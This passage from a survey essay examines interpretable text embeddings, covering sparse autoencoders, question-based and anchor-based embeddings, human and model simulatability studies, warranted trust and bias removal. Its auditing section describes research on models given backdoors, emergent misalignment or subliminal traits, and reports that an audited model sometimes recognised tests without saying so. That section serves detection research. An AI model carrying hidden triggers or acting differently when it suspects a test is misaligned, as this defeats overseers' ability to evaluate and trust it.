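Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that reconstruction also removes information. It can still make a property easier to extract, as sparse coding seems to have done for word vectors. But if an SAE has no feature for a property, the embedding may still encode it in the 11 to 19 per cent that the reconstruction missed.

### Discovering patterns and acting on them

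Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown patterns than at acting on known ones. They review two large evaluations in which researchers chose the concepts in advance. One covered 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features from the model Gemma 2 9B did no better than classifiers that used the model's hidden states directly. The other tested 500 concepts, and simple methods such as logistic regression and prompting detected them better than an SAE. Prompting and further training were also better than the SAE at making a model write about a chosen concept.

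Someone who already knows which concept to look for can train a probe on examples of it, and has little need for a dictionary of thousands of others. A dictionary is more useful for an open question, such as what makes people click on a headline. Movva's team trained an SAE on text embeddings, picked out the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than starting from the embeddings' own dimensions or asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found them more helpful.

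Errors also do less harm in this kind of work. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can test the idea without the feature by labeling the headlines for protests directly. It then doesn't matter if the feature missed some protest headlines, or if another training run would have split it in two. A search engine that ranks documents by the same feature would repeat the feature's mistakes in every search.

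The division isn't absolute, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge newer studies in which SAEs work well for known concepts. In one, researchers controlled a model's output by choosing the features more carefully. The paper's main examples of discovery also come from only two studies, one of which used a related method instead of a standard SAE.

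## Can embeddings be built from dimensions with stated meanings?

Researchers name the features of a sparse autoencoder only after training it. Others first decide what each dimension will mean and then calculate its value. An early example is the Binder ratings, which rate words on named kinds of experience. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) describes how later researchers estimated ratings for other words from ordinary embeddings. Newer methods cover whole texts, using yes/no questions as the dimensions and a language model to answer them.

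### One sentence as three answers

*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "A study shows that exercise is good for health." The table shows the answers to three questions for this sentence and for two invented sentences for comparison.

| Question | A study shows that exercise is good for health. | The minister promised more money for hospitals. | Researchers surveyed voters before the election. |
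|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about health? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is it about politics? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it describe research? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first sentence's embedding is [1, 0, 1]. The dot product of two such vectors is the number of questions answered "yes" for both texts. If the texts have *a* and *b* "yes" answers and share *s* of them, their cosine similarity is s/√(ab). The first two sentences have two "yes" answers each and share one, so their similarity is 1/√4 = 0.5. The first and third also have a similarity of 0.5, but one pair shares the subject of health, while the sentences in the other pair both describe research. An ordinary embedding would give the two scores without showing what each pair has in common.

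### Questions for predicting brain activity

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method as QA-Emb and used it to study how the brain responds to language. The study used brain scans of three people listening to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, and two smaller language models answered them about each ten-word stretch of the stories. A linear regression then predicted activity across the brain from the answers.

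The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.116. That was 26 per cent higher than with Eng1000, an older readable embedding whose 985 dimensions record how often a word occurs near particular other words. It was also 5 per cent higher than with BERT, but 7 per cent lower than with the best hidden states from LLaMA models. For one participant, 29 of the questions outperformed all 985 dimensions of Eng1000 (0.122 against 0.118).

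A researcher can interpret the fitted model from its weights. For example, the question "Does the sentence involve a description of a physical environment or setting?" had large weights in brain regions that neuroscientists already associate with places. *SCRIBE* (2026), a newer method for modelling brain activity, uses a 35-question version of QA-Emb as its closest interpretable competitor.

QA-Emb takes a lot of computation because a language model has to answer every question about every text. Benara and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict all 674 answers at once. Its answers matched the originals 88.5 per cent of the time, and the average correlation with brain activity barely changed (0.111 against 0.114). Predictions of brain activity can evidently stay about as accurate even when many individual answers change.

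The original answers can also be wrong. Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 sets of texts, each with one yes/no question, and accuracy was fairly high on average. But it was close to chance on the question "Is the input about math research?" The texts that weren't about math came from other quantitative fields, and the models answered "yes" to most of them.

### Questions that separate clusters

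GPT-4 wrote QA-Emb's brain questions from six prompts designed for that purpose. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, wanted questions that would work for any text. They found that questions written from a few example texts were often too general and got a "yes" too easily. Their system, CQG-MBQA, looks for more distinctive questions:

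1. Embed 6.8 million texts with AnglE, an ordinary text encoder, and sort them into 5,000 clusters.
2. For each cluster, show GPT-4o-mini six of its texts, 18 from the three nearest clusters and 18 from elsewhere. Ask for ten questions with the answer "yes" for the first six texts and "no" for the other 36.
3. Test each question on five texts from the cluster and five from outside it. The question's quality is the share of "yes" answers inside minus the share outside.
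4. Keep up to four of the best questions per cluster, and drop any that closely resemble a question already kept. This leaves 9,614 questions.
5. Have GPT-4o-mini answer each question for 1,000 texts, then train a small network to predict the answer from a text's AnglE embedding.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the second step with a cluster about whales and dolphins. "Does it live in water?" also fits sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" also fits giraffes. A question about using echolocation to hunt fits only the whales and dolphins. A question that gets a "yes" for all five test texts inside its cluster and for one of the five outside has a quality of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

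The fifth step makes the method affordable. Sun and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about 8.8 million passages would cost $244,551. The trained predictors answer the same questions for about $41, including the cost of their training data.

### How many questions would a reader have to check?

Sun and colleagues measure readability by "cognitive load", the number of questions that get a "yes" for both texts in a pair, which equals the dot product of the two vectors. On seven sets of sentence pairs, the average load was 449 for CQG-MBQA, 1,467 for questions written by QA-Emb's method, and 6 for an embedding with one dimension per vocabulary token.

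Nobody is likely to read 449 questions to find out why two sentences are similar. Using fewer questions leaves less to read, and similarity scores level off at about 3,000 questions, so many could be removed with little effect on the scores. Raising the threshold, the predicted probability above which an answer counts as "yes", also leaves fewer shared answers, but it lowers the scores.

Despite its name, cognitive load only counts the questions answered "yes" for both texts. No one timed readers or tested what they understood. A vague question adds as much to the count as a precise one, and an embedding with "no" for every answer would have the best possible load, zero. The count also omits questions answered "yes" for only one text, although these lower the cosine similarity and would help explain why the two texts differ.

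### Replacing specific questions with general ones

Oda and colleagues shorten the list of questions by arranging them in a hierarchy. They sort the same 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, divide each cluster into five, and repeat the division twice. At each level, GPT-4o-mini writes questions that separate the clusters, as in CQG-MBQA.

They then link each specific question to a general one from the larger cluster that contains the specific question's cluster. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the questions as statements, and another model estimates the probability that the specific statement implies each general one. The general question with the highest probability becomes the specific question's "parent". For example, a question about species of flies could have a parent about insects. When two texts share several specific questions with the same parent, the reader sees only the parent.

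The table shows how the four levels performed without this replacement. Sentence similarity is the rank correlation between cosine similarities and human ratings, multiplied by 100. Clustering scores reach 100 when the clusters match the true categories exactly, and search scores are nDCG@10 multiplied by 100.

| Level | Clusters | Questions | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
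| 1 | 40 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 200 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 4,996 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |

Oda and colleagues consider the third level the best compromise, because cognitive load rises sharply at the fourth while scores improve only slightly. The gain is small for similarity and clustering, but in search, using the third level instead of the fourth lowers the score by 4.3 points, or about a seventh.

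The hierarchy itself doesn't improve the embedding. Oda and colleagues also rebuilt CQG-MBQA with 16,419 questions, and its scores were within a point of the fourth level's on all three tasks. The hierarchy lowers the load by showing the reader general parent questions instead of specific ones. This doesn't affect the scores because the system still compares texts by their specific answers. The reader therefore sees a summary of the calculation, which can be inaccurate. For many pairs of levels, only a little over two thirds of the specific questions probably implied the general ones linked to them, and that estimate comes from the same model that chose the links.

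In one of their own examples, the query "what level is blood pressure too low" and a passage that answered it shared four of the listed questions. Replacing these with their parents left two, one about "enhancing understanding or skills" and one about "physical or anatomical concepts". The topic was lost, since neither question mentions blood pressure or even health.

General questions may still be the better choice when the number of dimensions is limited. Oda and colleagues compared higher-level, more general questions with random samples of the same number of specific ones. With a threshold of 0.7, the general questions usually gave better similarity scores, because the specific ones nearly always got a "no". With a threshold of 0.3, there was little difference.

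### Similarity to anchor texts

Some designs don't use questions. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes embeddings divided into named blocks of dimensions, where each block measures similarity in one respect, such as negation. The individual dimensions within a block are not named. *iBERT* (2025) builds each token's vector from a few learned "sense" vectors, whose meanings also have to be worked out afterwards.

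In *LDIR*, Wang, Shen and Huang (2025) define each dimension by an example. They choose 200 or 500 "anchor texts" from the same collection of 6.8 million. A text's value in each dimension is its cosine similarity to one anchor, calculated with an ordinary encoder such as AnglE. To get a varied set of anchors, they use farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds a text far from all those already chosen.

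The table shows four dimensions for the titles of two scientific papers, one about recognising names in text and one about a patch antenna.

| Subject of the anchor text | Paper on recognising names | Paper on an antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting names and relations from text | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Detecting emotions in conversations with a tutoring program | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| A slot antenna for fast wireless links | 0.38 | 0.69 |
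| An antenna that combines two slot antennas | 0.36 | 0.66 |

A reader can trace every number to a particular text, but has to guess what the two texts have in common. The value of 0.53 might reflect a shared topic (language technology), a shared academic style or something else. Even the clearly unrelated pairs score well above zero. Wang and colleagues themselves rate LDIR's interpretability as "medium". They rate question-based embeddings "high" and ordinary ones "low".

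When all vectors have length 1, cosine similarity to a fixed anchor is a dot product with a fixed vector. Each LDIR dimension is therefore a direction in AnglE's space, named after the text whose embedding points that way. This may explain why LDIR performs well with so few dimensions, since several hundred varied directions preserve much of the embeddings' arrangement. The choice of anchors matters little when there are many, as anchors chosen at random did about as well at 800 dimensions as those chosen by farthest point sampling.

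LDIR embeddings have far fewer dimensions than CQG-MBQA embeddings, but they don't necessarily take up less storage. At 32 bits per number, LDIR's 500 dimensions take up 16,000 bits, whereas CQG-MBQA's 9,614 yes/no answers take up 9,614 bits.

It is also harder to read than its cognitive load suggests. Wang and colleagues calculated the load after setting each text's highest values to 1 and the rest to 0. With 500 anchors, the average load was 14, far below CQG-MBQA's 449. This simplified version scored 75.9 on sentence similarity, lower than CQG-MBQA's 77.6. The full version scored 82.8, but it uses all 500 anchors in every comparison.

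Wang and colleagues tried to make the dimensions more specific by measuring similarity to 200 anchors with four encoders, trained on grammar, meaning, sentiment and logical inference. Scores fell much further, from an average of 81.4 with the standard 500-anchor version to 61.4 on three of the similarity datasets. The choice of encoders may have caused part of the drop, since three of the four were not trained to judge similarity.

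### When "yes" does not mean yes

CQG-MBQA's predictors matched GPT-4o-mini on 96 per cent of answers for texts outside their training data. This figure is high partly because about 88 per cent of the answers were "no". Only 74 per cent of the predictors' "yes" answers, which are the ones a reader sees in an explanation, matched GPT-4o-mini's. If errors on the two texts in a pair were independent, only about 55 per cent of shared "yes" answers (0.74²) would match GPT-4o-mini's for both texts.

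The questions also describe their clusters less well than the filtering suggests. Half of the texts sampled for each question came from the cluster it was written for, but only about 12 per cent of all answers were "yes". Even if every "yes" was for a text from that cluster, the average question would fit less than a quarter of the texts sampled from it.

Errors are hard to notice because the predictors receive only a text's AnglE embedding, not the text. Their output can depend on anything in the embedding that tended to go with a "yes" during training, such as the text's style. Oda and colleagues' system works the same way. It output "yes" to the question of whether the seven-word query about blood pressure was likely to be used in academic settings or coursework.

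Good scores on standard tasks don't show that the answers are right. Suppose the questions were replaced with 10,000 random cuts through AnglE's space, and each text was described by which side of each cut it falls on. As with the signs of randomly rotated coordinates, the share of cuts that put two texts on the same side would depend on the angle between their embeddings. Counting those cuts would therefore reproduce AnglE's similarities almost perfectly, although none of the cuts would mean anything. A better test would compare the predicted answers with those of people who had read the texts.

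*QIME* (Tang, Lin et al., 2026) presents a question-based embedding for medical texts, and one version builds it without answering the questions. This version embeds the text and all 8,855 questions with MedEmbed, a medical text encoder, and sets the dimensions for the 256 questions most similar to the text to 1. A refined version also avoids choosing questions that are too similar to each other. In both versions, a 1 means that the question is relevant to the text, not that the answer is yes. For example, a note that rules out an infection might be very similar to a question about whether there is one.

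Tang and colleagues compared the top dimensions of three systems for a note about a patient with a history of lung cancer and new chest pain. A scan showed no blocked coronary artery but did show that the cancer had spread.

| System | Some of the top dimensions |
|---|---|
| LDIR | A personal story about chest pain and a pregnancy test; a horoscope for people born under Cancer |
| CQG-MBQA | Does the article discuss medical conditions or treatments? Is it free of extreme diets and quick fixes? |
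| QIME | Is there a focus on pain control in cancer patients? Is there evidence of a bacterial infection of the heart? |

CQG-MBQA's answers are true but give almost no information about this patient. QIME's questions are much more specific, but the note doesn't mention an infection, so a doctor who read the 1 as a "yes" would be misled. The horoscope shows the weakness of anchors, since its match with the note may depend on little more than the word "cancer".

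### What readability costs in each task

CQG-MBQA, the hierarchical version and the best version of LDIR all start from AnglE embeddings, so comparing them with AnglE shows what is lost in making the dimensions readable. The scores below are averages over the same datasets.

| Embedding | Dimensions | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | 1,024 | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
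| LDIR, 500 anchors | 500 | 82.8 | 38.7 | 46.7 |
| LDIR, 200 anchors | 200 | 82.0 | 38.4 | 45.6 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| Questions by QA-Emb's method | 10,654 | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| One dimension per token | 28,996 | 56.2 | 10.6 | 24.0 |

The QA-Emb row understates how well the method can perform, because Sun and colleagues used one general prompt instead of task-specific prompts, and they predicted the answers as in CQG-MBQA.

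The two main question-based embeddings keep 90 to 92 per cent of AnglE's score for sentence similarity and 84 to 90 per cent for clustering. Sun and colleagues describe CQG-MBQA as comparable to many advanced opaque models. This is fair for similarity, where it outperforms one version of the encoder SimCSE (75.4), but the opaque model it was built from does considerably better.

Performance drops most on search, where the question-based embeddings keep only 53 to 56 per cent of AnglE's score, while LDIR with 500 anchors keeps 83 per cent. BM25, which matches ordinary words and is at least as easy to interpret, scores 43.2. The hierarchical version does slightly better than BM25 on MS MARCO (69.7 against 68.4), but far worse on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims (25.4 against 68.7). Thousands of questions about topics and style probably can't replace the exact technical terms that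 distinguish one paper from others on the same subject.

Questions can still improve search when combined with word matching. In a small test by Benara and colleagues, the word-matching method BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77 and QA-Emb had 0.45, but the two combined reached 0.80.

Opitz and colleagues suggest that question-based embeddings fall short because it is hard to find questions that suit every kind of text. Results from narrower uses support this. When Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the relevant questions from a set of 100 (about 26 on average), a measure of how well the embeddings separated categories rose from 0.095 to 0.191. In brain research, embeddings built from questions written for the purpose scored only 7 per cent below the best opaque model. For QIME, Tang and colleagues gave the model that wrote the questions a list of relevant medical concepts. Without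 that list, QIME's best average search score dropped from 41.1 to 37.7.

The medical results also show how much performance can depend on what a 1 means.

| Medical embedding | Clustering | Sentence similarity | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEmbed | 44.6 | 87.0 | 49.4 |
| QIME, predicted answers | 43.6 | 61.9 | 32.2 |
| QIME, most similar questions | 44.9 | 79.7 | 41.1 |
| LDIR, 500 anchors | 40.1 | 79.3 | 39.1 |

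With predicted answers, making the embeddings readable lowered scores by about one point in clustering, 25 in similarity and 17 in search. Choosing the most similar questions removed the loss in clustering and cut the other two to about 7 and 8 points, but readers can no longer take a 1 in those embeddings as a "yes". The similarity figures are less certain than the others because they come from only 100 sentence pairs.

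## Does reading the dimensions help people understand a model and trust it rightly?

A dimension can have a clear label and still be useless to the person reading it. To find out whether labels help, researchers can define understanding by what a person can do. Someone who understands a model can predict its output on new inputs, predict how changing an input will affect the output, and find the model's faults. With a classifier of beer reviews, for example, they could say how it will classify "not bad for the price", whether the classification will flip if "bad" becomes "awful", and which kinds of review it gets wrong.

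### Understanding as prediction

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures what explanations add to it:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them.

A person's prediction of a model's output counts as accurate if it matches that output, even when the output is wrong. Suppose a classifier with two possible labels gets 85 of 100 reviews right. A person who judges every review correctly will match it 85 times without knowing anything about how it works. If explanations raise her score to 93 and she still matches all the right outputs, she has predicted 8 of the model's 15 mistakes. The score of 93 would mean little without the baseline of 85. testingthewaters proposes a similar minimum standard, that people should learn more about a model's behaviour from an explanation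 than from the prompt.

The timing of explanations matters too, because an explanation of a particular output may reveal that output. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore shows explanations only with practice examples, then tests predictions on new texts without explanations.

### Trust that follows reliability

People can also trust a model without understanding it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues (2020) call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. Trustworthiness always concerns a particular "contract", such as giving correct answers or treating two groups equally, and a model may keep one contract while breaking another. If a user trusts a tool because of its polished interface, her trust is unwarranted, because she would still trust the tool if its predictions got worse. The paper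 cites a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

An explanation can have the same effect as a polished interface. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and a user accepts some and checks the rest. The table compares two hypothetical explanations.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
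|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80% |
| Explanation A | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Explanation B | 64 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 91% |

Explanation A raises acceptance from 60 to 80 per cent for right and wrong answers alike. The user is more confident but no better at spotting errors, and she accepts four more wrong answers. Explanation B helps her tell right answers from wrong ones. If a study measured only how often people accept the model's answers, A would look better, because it leads to 80 acceptances and B to 70.

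Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring people's trust, changing how reliable the model is (for instance by handicapping it), and then measuring trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. With explanation A, people would still accept 80 per cent of the answers even if half were wrong.

The test must also give users a reason to rely on the model. If a user already knows the answer, or a mistake would have no consequences for her, asking whether she trusts the model reveals little.

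Warranted distrust is also useful. Even a classifier that is right only half the time on a yes/no question can help if an explanation shows that it is usually right about restaurants and usually wrong about hotels, because people then know when to rely on it.

### A study with people

No controlled study appears to have given people explanations built from single embedding dimensions and asked them to predict, correct or rely on a model. The nearest evidence comes from *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its classifier, ECO-Concept, turns the hidden states of a small transformer into 20 numbers, one for each concept it learns during training, and scores each class with a weighted sum of those numbers. These are readable dimensions of a sort, but the model learns them for a single task. During training,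 language models check whether each concept makes sense, and the classifier adjusts its concepts in response.

Sun and colleagues tested 24 people recruited online on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. The classifiers judged whether a review was positive and which of four topics an article belonged to. Participants first classified the texts themselves, then saw an explanation from one of four methods, predicted the classifier's output, and rated their confidence.

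| Explanation | Beer: matched the model (%) | Beer: confidence | News: matched the model (%) | News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 4.52 | 70.8 | 4.44 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3 | 4.22 | 78.3 | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0 | 4.28 | 78.3 | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7 | 4.13 | 83.3 | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3 | 4.45 | 86.7 | 4.55 |

Every kind of explanation raised the number of matches, and ECO-Concept raised it most. But its lead over Cockatiel was only one answer on the beer task and two on the news task. Three people answered each question, so each method had about 60 answers per task.

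The gains probably overstate how much people understood. Participants saw how much each concept contributed to each class for the text they were judging. Since ECO-Concept adds up those contributions to get its output, participants could read the answer from the explanation instead of predicting it. The experiment doesn't show whether they could have predicted the model's output on a new review without an explanation.

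The comparison group has a weakness too. In the first round, people gave their own opinion of the text rather than guessing what a model would say. Sun and colleagues had chosen texts on which every model was 80 to 90 per cent accurate, so even a perfect reader would have matched the model only that often. The second round also let participants reread the same text.

Sun and colleagues conclude that their explanations increase people's trust in the model's predictions, but average confidence rose only on news, from 4.44 to 4.55, and fell slightly on beer. With the other three methods, it fell in five of six cases even though people matched the model more often. The ratings also measure how sure participants were of their own guesses, not whether they believed the model was right. Sun and colleagues did not compare confidence for right and wrong outputs, and misjudging a beer review has no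 consequences, so the study can't show whether anyone's trust was warranted.

### Why a coherent label is not enough

Sun and colleagues also ran an intrusion test with four passages per question. For the beer concepts, people succeeded 48 per cent of the time with Concept-Shap and 50 per cent with ProtoTEx, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Although the two methods were about equally coherent, people matched the model's output 83 per cent of the time with one and 95 per cent with the other. These results show that methods with similar coherence can differ in how well they help people predict the model's output, but four methods are too few to establish how coherence and prediction relate.

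Even if a dimension's label is right, people can't predict an output from the dimension without knowing how the model uses it. Suppose a hotel-review classifier has three coherent dimensions, for cleanliness, noise and price, and a review has the values (1, 3, 2). With weights of 2, −0.5 and −0.2, the total is 2 − 1.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the review counts as positive. If the weight for cleanliness were 1 instead of 2, the total would be −0.9 and the review would count as negative, even though the labels would be the same.

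Descriptions of MLP neurons are similarly incomplete if they cover only what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap studied a "John" neuron whose automatic description would let a reader tell when it would fire but not what effect that would have.

Cai and colleagues aimed to explain search relevance scores "in terms people can understand", but they did not test whether people who read the descriptions could predict how the features affect a score.

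### Language models in place of people

Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers have language models make the predictions instead. The original *ConSim* study, which used GPT-4o-mini this way, comes closest to testing embedding dimensions directly. Its classifiers sorted biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. Poché and colleagues took the vector that each classifier computes just before its decision and explained that vector in several ways. In one version, each "concept" was one of the vector's dimensions, described by the words with the highest and lowest values in it.

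Other versions used ICA, PCA, SAEs, singular value decomposition (SVD, which is closely related to PCA) or non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). NMF rebuilds vectors only by adding parts together, so it works only if the embeddings contain no negative numbers. Poché and colleagues therefore also trained versions of two models that produce embeddings without negative numbers. The table ranks the methods by how often they beat each other, with 1 as the best rank.

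| Model | Own dimensions | NMF | SAE | ICA | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 4 | – | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| DistilBERT, no negative values | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| T5 | 4 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| T5, no negative values | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | – | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| All settings | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

In the ordinary versions of DistilBERT and T5, showing GPT-4o-mini the model's own dimensions was worse than showing no explanation. In the versions without negative values, those dimensions ranked first and second. Most rotations of such an embedding would introduce negative values, so it has a privileged basis, which may be why its dimensions are easier to use.

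These rankings may not extend to other embeddings. Most of the classifiers were fine-tuned for their tasks, and in a vector computed just before the decision, single dimensions may correspond unusually closely to the classes. The ranks also don't show how large the differences are. When GPT-4o-mini saw the real class names, no kind of explanation made a clear difference, apparently because it classified the texts itself. Explanations clearly helped only after Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0".

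Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the experiment with newer models and found that predictors can score well on both versions of the test without any information about the classifier. They chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. But predictors that saw only the task and the class names scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7).

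The content of the explanations often made little difference. When the task was to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, the SAE's main concept for dentists included "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while SVD's included "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" and counted as evidence against that class. Both methods averaged 71.2 per cent. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to distinguish, such as anger and annoyance, but this pattern depended on the predictor. Three of the four language models made small gains, while Llama 3.1 8B tended to do worse with explanations.

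Hiding the class names creates the other shortcut. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately empty explanation that only names the class the model predicted, so a text labelled "Class_0" gets the concept "surgeon". This explanation reveals what "Class_0" means but nothing about how the classifier works, and it still outscored every real method. Some of the advantage of SAEs and NMF in the original study may therefore come from concepts that give away the hidden names.

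Fluent wording doesn't necessarily help either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how other models would answer altered questions. Explanations that used a simple template to point to the most important sentences helped it substantially more than ones a language model had rewritten to read smoothly. People might still find the smoother version more convincing, which is how explanation A could arise in practice.

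Language models can compare far more explanations than people can, but nobody has shown that people would rank these methods in the same order. A language model may also be much better at the classification task than the people who need the explanation.

### Detecting harmful text and finding hidden behaviour

Finding faults is a more practical test of understanding. The evidence for it is more encouraging, though it concerns MLP neurons rather than embedding dimensions. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap detected harmful text without training a classifier. They selected neurons by the passages that activate them, their automatically generated descriptions and the concepts they add to the output, then used those neurons' activity as the warning signal.

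The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore most useful when nobody has labelled examples yet, such as when a new kind of harm appears. A 2024 report on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, similarly found that SAE features improved classifiers for text about biological weapons in a few situations, but that classifiers trained on the model's raw activations were a strong and simpler alternative.

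Auditing is harder because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model. They used models that researchers had deliberately given a fault:

- **Backdoors:** the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the text.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model behave badly in many other situations.
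- **Subliminal learning:** the model picks up a trait from another model's output, even though the output seems to have nothing to do with that trait.

The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and methods based on it could find them from the models' weights. Fine-tuning mostly seems to repurpose existing neurons, so what researchers know about a neuron in the original model can still help afterwards.

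This is better evidence of usefulness than an intrusion test, because the auditor has to discover something about the model's behaviour. However, the comparison requires the original model, and a fault planted by researchers may be easier to find than an accidental one. The detection results are also little evidence of human understanding, because a Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons.

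In other audits, researchers read the whole hidden state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with such descriptions did better than agents without them.

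Training rewards these descriptions for helping the second model rebuild the hidden state, not for being true, so a description could contain a false statement that happens to help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes this kind of research over a complete account of how models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models can solve more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems.

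### Bias

Karwa and Singh hope that knowing what each dimension encodes will help reduce bias and make AI use more responsible. But they tested only linguistic properties such as tense, not social attributes such as gender, and did not examine any decisions about people, so their results are not evidence for or against this hope.

In the best-known attempt to use such knowledge, in 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for gender in static word vectors. They found a direction that separates pairs such as "he" and "she", and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Measured along that direction, the corrected vectors were unbiased.

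Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that much of the bias remained outside the direction that the correction had removed. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly towards each gender before the correction and used an algorithm to sort their corrected vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before the correction. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser".

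Concept erasure can make outputs fairer, but retraining may undo much of the improvement. The *LEACE* paper tested its method on a classifier that predicts people's professions from BERT embeddings of their biographies. If the classifier recognises 80 per cent of male surgeons but only 65 per cent of female ones, the gap for that profession is 0.15. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap from about 0.20 to 0.08, but it rose to about 0.16 when the classifier was retrained on the erased embeddings. The retrained classifier had probably learned to use other information correlated with gender, so anyone who trains a new system on erased embeddings still has to test its outputs.

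People also need to say which kind of fairness they want, since equal error rates for two groups, for example, are a different requirement from equal approval rates. Jacovi and colleagues note that no single formula covers everything people mean by fairness, and they suggest testing a model on data designed for the specific contract, such as equal performance for two racial groups. A good result would give people a reason to trust the model in that respect, even if they couldn't interpret any of its dimensions.

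Readable dimensions could still help people notice that a model needs testing. If a hiring model has a strong feature for gender, that is a good reason to check whether the model's decisions depend on that feature. Researchers could show people explanations of several classifiers, some with a known gender gap and some without, and ask which they would trust to treat men and women equally. Both studies by Poché and colleagues used biographies from a dataset created to study gender bias, but they tested only whether language models could predict the classifiers' outputs.
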